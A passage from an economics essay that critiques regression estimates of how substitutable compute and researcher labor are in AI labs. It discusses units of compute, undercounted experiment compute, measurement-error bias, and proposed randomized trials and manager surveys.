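If every experiment had to be as large as the lab's training compute for the year, the lab could run E/T of them. The factor x allows for learning from smaller runs. If a run one-thousandth of that size is just as informative, x is 1,000. One experiment then costs pT/x. Replacing E with N and p with pT/x in the regression, and rearranging, gives

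ln(E/L) = σ ln(w/p) + (1−σ) ln T + a constant.

In practice, the only change is adding training compute to the regression as another variable. A fixed x is part of the constant, so the size of x doesn't matter.

The table shows the main estimates and the checks on them, with standard errors in parentheses.

| Sample or method | Observations | σ with compute in FLOP | σ with compute in frontier experiments |
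|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 27 | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onward | 16 | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 23 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 11 | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 27 | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |
| Price adjusted for better algorithms | 27 | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

σ cannot be negative in this model, but the estimate of −0.10 is less than one standard error from zero, so it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, labs need researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so hiring more people without running more experiments adds nothing.

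The standard errors in the table are probably too small, because they treat each lab as a cluster of related observations and there are only four labs. Whitfill and Wu also simulated errors in their data, which raised the standard errors of the main estimates to 0.66 and 0.42. Even then, the FLOP estimate is more than two standard errors above 1 and the other estimate is more than two below it. From 2020 onward, however, the FLOP estimate is less than one standard error above 1, so data from those years alone can't show whether the inputs are substitutes.

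If better algorithms also make experiments cheaper, the effective price of compute fell faster than rent per FLOP, and the FLOP estimate drops to 0.89. The other estimate hardly changes, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and for frontier training in the same proportion, so their effect cancels out of N.

### Why the answer reverses

Over several years, a hypothetical lab triples its headcount, and its experiment compute and training compute both grow 18-fold. Wages stay the same, the price per FLOP halves, and newer chips perform 1.5 times as many FLOP per hour.

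| Unit for compute | Change in price relative to wages | Change in quantity per worker | Change in compute bill relative to payroll | Implied σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP | × 0.5 | × 6 | × 3 | 2.58 |
| GPU-hours | × 0.75 | × 4 | × 3 | 4.8 |
| Frontier experiments | × 9 | × 1/3 | × 3 | 0.50 |

A FLOP became cheaper, but a frontier-sized experiment became nine times as expensive, because it needs 18 times as many FLOP at half the price. The lab's accounts are identical in all three rows. Its compute bill triples relative to its payroll whatever the unit. With all growth in logarithms, the regression equation for two dates becomes

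σ = 1 + (growth of compute bill relative to payroll) / (growth of wage relative to the price of compute).

When compute's share of the budget rises, the numerator is positive. The denominator is positive if the chosen unit became cheaper relative to wages and negative if it became more expensive. If compute is measured in FLOP, which became cheaper, the rising share looks like evidence that compute and labor are substitutes, since the lab bought much more compute as its price fell relative to wages. The same rise looks like evidence of complements if the unit is a frontier experiment, which became more expensive, because the lab kept paying for something it couldn't easily replace.

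GPU-hours give a σ above 1 here, as FLOP do, only because rents fell. If rents rise faster than wages and compute's share keeps growing, GPU-hours will give a σ below 1.

This calculation gives 0.50 for frontier experiments, while the regression gives −0.10. They can differ partly because the model requires the coefficient on ln T to equal 1−σ, and the regression does not impose this. If σ is −0.10, that coefficient should be 1.10, but the published tables omit it, so readers can't use it to test the model.

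### Which version is more believable?

Whitfill and Wu see better data as the main advantage of the FLOP version. Their main argument against it is that adding training compute should not change σ if FLOP were the right unit, but it changes σ enormously. They say they would choose the frontier version if they had to, but that this reasoning is far from conclusive, because adding a variable can worsen the bias when both models are wrong.

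The frontier version has a serious weakness of its own. Experiment compute is always one-third of training compute in the data, so the number of experiments, N, is fixed by assumption at x/3 for every lab in every year. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot.

The assumption also makes the regression nearly circular. Since E is T/3, the left side is

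ln(E/L) = ln T − ln L − ln 3,

and ln T is on the right side too. The regression would give exactly the same σ with −ln L alone on the left. An estimate near zero therefore shows only that headcount had little relation to relative prices once training compute was held constant. The regression explains 98% of the variation in compute per worker, but that is weak support for the model when training compute is partly explaining itself.

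Still, there are good reasons to take the frontier experiment seriously as a unit. Research compute has grown about ten-million-fold since AlexNet, an influential 2012 image classifier, but the number of near-frontier experiments has grown far less. People who doubt that compute is a bottleneck sometimes point out that all this extra compute did not become useless for lack of researchers. But it probably would have stopped helping long ago if nobody had been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet.

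The AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected experiment compute to be a bottleneck, but they also thought abundant AI labor could get much more out of limited compute, partly by running experiments at smaller scales. In the model, learning more from small runs means a higher x. If x rose during the period, it would no longer be part of the constant, and its growth could bias the estimate of σ.

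In a later paper, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker treat experiment compute as the only research input. They chose this assumption mainly because it is plausible and simplifies the model, so it is not additional evidence that compute and labor are complements.

### The gap between inferred FLOP and spending

The one-third rule gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP for OpenAI in 2023 and 2024. A critic priced this at about $30 million, less than a thirtieth of the research compute OpenAI reported for 2024 alone. An H100 running at 35% of its 16-bit peak speed performs about 1.25 × 10^18 operations an hour, so the total would take roughly 10 million GPU-hours, and the critic's price works out to about $2.90 per GPU-hour.

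The gap is about 150-fold if experiment compute includes all the R&D compute outside final training runs, which cost OpenAI about $4.5 billion in 2024. Two errors multiply to produce it:

- The training compute in the data, about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, would have cost roughly $90 million. Epoch AI put OpenAI's final runs at about $500 million, or 5.5 times as much. Much of this was for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained on an estimated 40,000 to 100,000 H100s in 2024 but released in 2025, after the study's period.
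- The one-third is the ratio of OpenAI's reported research compute spending to its training compute spending, but the training figure covers much more than final runs. By Epoch AI's estimates, other R&D compute cost nine times as much as final runs, which is 27 times the assumed ratio.

Whitfill and Wu replied that a constant undercount would not affect σ. If true experiment compute is q times the measured amount, the regression becomes

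ln(measured E/L) = σ ln(w/p) − ln q + a constant.

A fixed q only changes the constant, and it can differ between labs because each lab has its own constant. Denain and Wu found that MiniMax and Z.ai use a larger fraction of their R&D compute for final runs than OpenAI does, but this would not be a problem if such differences were stable.

The reply fails if q changed along with relative prices. In that case,

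estimated σ = true σ − s,

where s is the percentage by which q rises when w/p rises by 1%. There is some reason to think that q did rise. Cottier and colleagues' median estimate for four earlier models implies 1.2 units of other development compute for every unit in the final run, while the 2024 estimate for OpenAI implies about nine. If both are right, q rose from about 3.6 to 27, or 7.5-fold. If w/p quadrupled over the same years, s is ln 7.5 / ln 4 = 1.45, and an estimate of 2.58 would correspond to a true σ of about 4.0. The fourfold change is only an illustration, and the two estimates of development compute rest on different kinds of evidence.

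Correcting an undercount of this kind would move the two versions further apart. Compute's share of spending would rise by even more in the corrected data, and in the two-date formula a larger rise pushes σ further from 1 in both units. Compute and labor would then look like even stronger substitutes in the FLOP version and even stronger complements in the frontier version.

### Why not divide spending by rent?

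Since OpenAI's spending is better known than its FLOP, an analyst could calculate experiment compute as spending divided by rent instead of using the inferred FLOP. This would make the estimated level of compute much more accurate, but any error in rent would then affect both sides of the regression.

Suppose the analyst's figure for rent is 25% too high in one year. Calculated compute per worker is then 20% too low, and so is the calculated ratio of the wage to the price of compute. Errors like this move the data points along a line with a slope of 1, whatever the true σ is. If the errors are unrelated to true prices, the estimate tends toward

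estimated σ = (1 − h) × true σ + h,

where h is the fraction of the variation in measured ln(w/p) that comes from errors. When the quantity of compute comes from a separate source, as in the study, an error in rent affects only the price side. The estimate is then (1 − h) × true σ, which is too close to zero.

| Variation due to errors in rent (h) | Separate quantity, true σ = 2.58 | Spending divided by rent, true σ = 2.58 | Spending divided by rent, true σ = 0 |
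|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.58 | 2.58 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 2.06 | 2.26 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 1.29 | 1.79 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.52 | 1.32 | 0.80 |

If the rental data were poor enough, dividing spending by rent would make any lab appear to have a Cobb-Douglas index. Kemp (1962), in *Errors of Measurement and Bias in Estimates of Import Demand Parameters*, warned trade economists of a similar bias from calculating import quantities by dividing import values by an inaccurate price index.

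The study already has this problem on the labor side. For most of DeepMind's observations and a few of OpenAI's, the wage is total staff spending divided by headcount. If PitchBook's headcount is too high in some year, both compute per worker and the wage are too low, which again pushes σ toward 1.

Errors in rent may also help explain why the frontier estimate is so close to zero. Training compute and w/p both rose strongly over the period, so holding training compute constant removes most of the true variation in w/p but leaves most of the errors. As a partial check, Whitfill and Wu repeated the regressions with an instrument, using only the part of w/p that local wages for skilled workers predict. Those wages should be unrelated to errors in GPU rents, so this removes the bias toward zero. Both estimates rose, as they should if errors had been lowering them, but only to 2.77 and 0.13.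 However, local wages are a weak predictor of w/p in the frontier version, just below the usual standard for a reliable instrument, so the check is less convincing for the estimate where it matters more.

An analyst who wants to use spending data could instead take the quantity of compute from chip counts and the price from rental contracts, so that the same error does not enter both. The analyst could also use a second rental index as the instrument, but this works only if the errors in the two indices are unrelated, which is doubtful when both rely on list prices.

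### Randomized allocations and surveys

Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, describe the study's findings as inconclusive. They would prefer randomized trials that require neither data on rents or wages nor the assumption that labs minimize costs.

Randomized trials would also remove much of the problem with units. If the teams worked at the same time, on the same type of chip and toward the same frontier model, the estimate of σ would be the same whether compute was measured in FLOP, GPU-hours or frontier experiments, because these units would differ only by constant factors. But such a trial would not show whether research needs more compute as frontier models grow, which is the main point on which the two versions differ. To test that, a lab would have to repeat the trial with larger models or vary the size of the model each team is trying to improve.

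Cunningham and colleagues suggest replacing human labor with AI labor in these trials because researchers' time is more expensive. The result might not apply to human researchers, but it would be directly relevant to research done by AI systems.

The cheapest proposal is to survey research managers. In the CES model, the survey's three answers are enough to calculate σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor. The answer for doubling both compute and labor shows how strongly progress responds to total research input, and the other two then determine compute's weight and σ.

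The next table shows the answers that different values of σ imply if compute and labor have equal weights and doubling both doubles progress.

| σ | Progress with twice the compute | Progress with ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00-fold | 1.00-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.33-fold | 1.82-fold |
| 1 | 1.41-fold | 3.16-fold |
| 2.58 | 1.47-fold | 4.61-fold |

Managers could easily tell a σ of 0 from a σ of 2.58, because doubling compute alone would do nothing in the first case and raise progress by 47% in the second. They could hardly tell 2.58 from 1, because a σ of 1 would give a 41% gain, which is too close to 47% to distinguish by guessing. Asking about ten times the compute would separate these two values much better, but few managers have seen their compute grow tenfold while their staff stayed the same.
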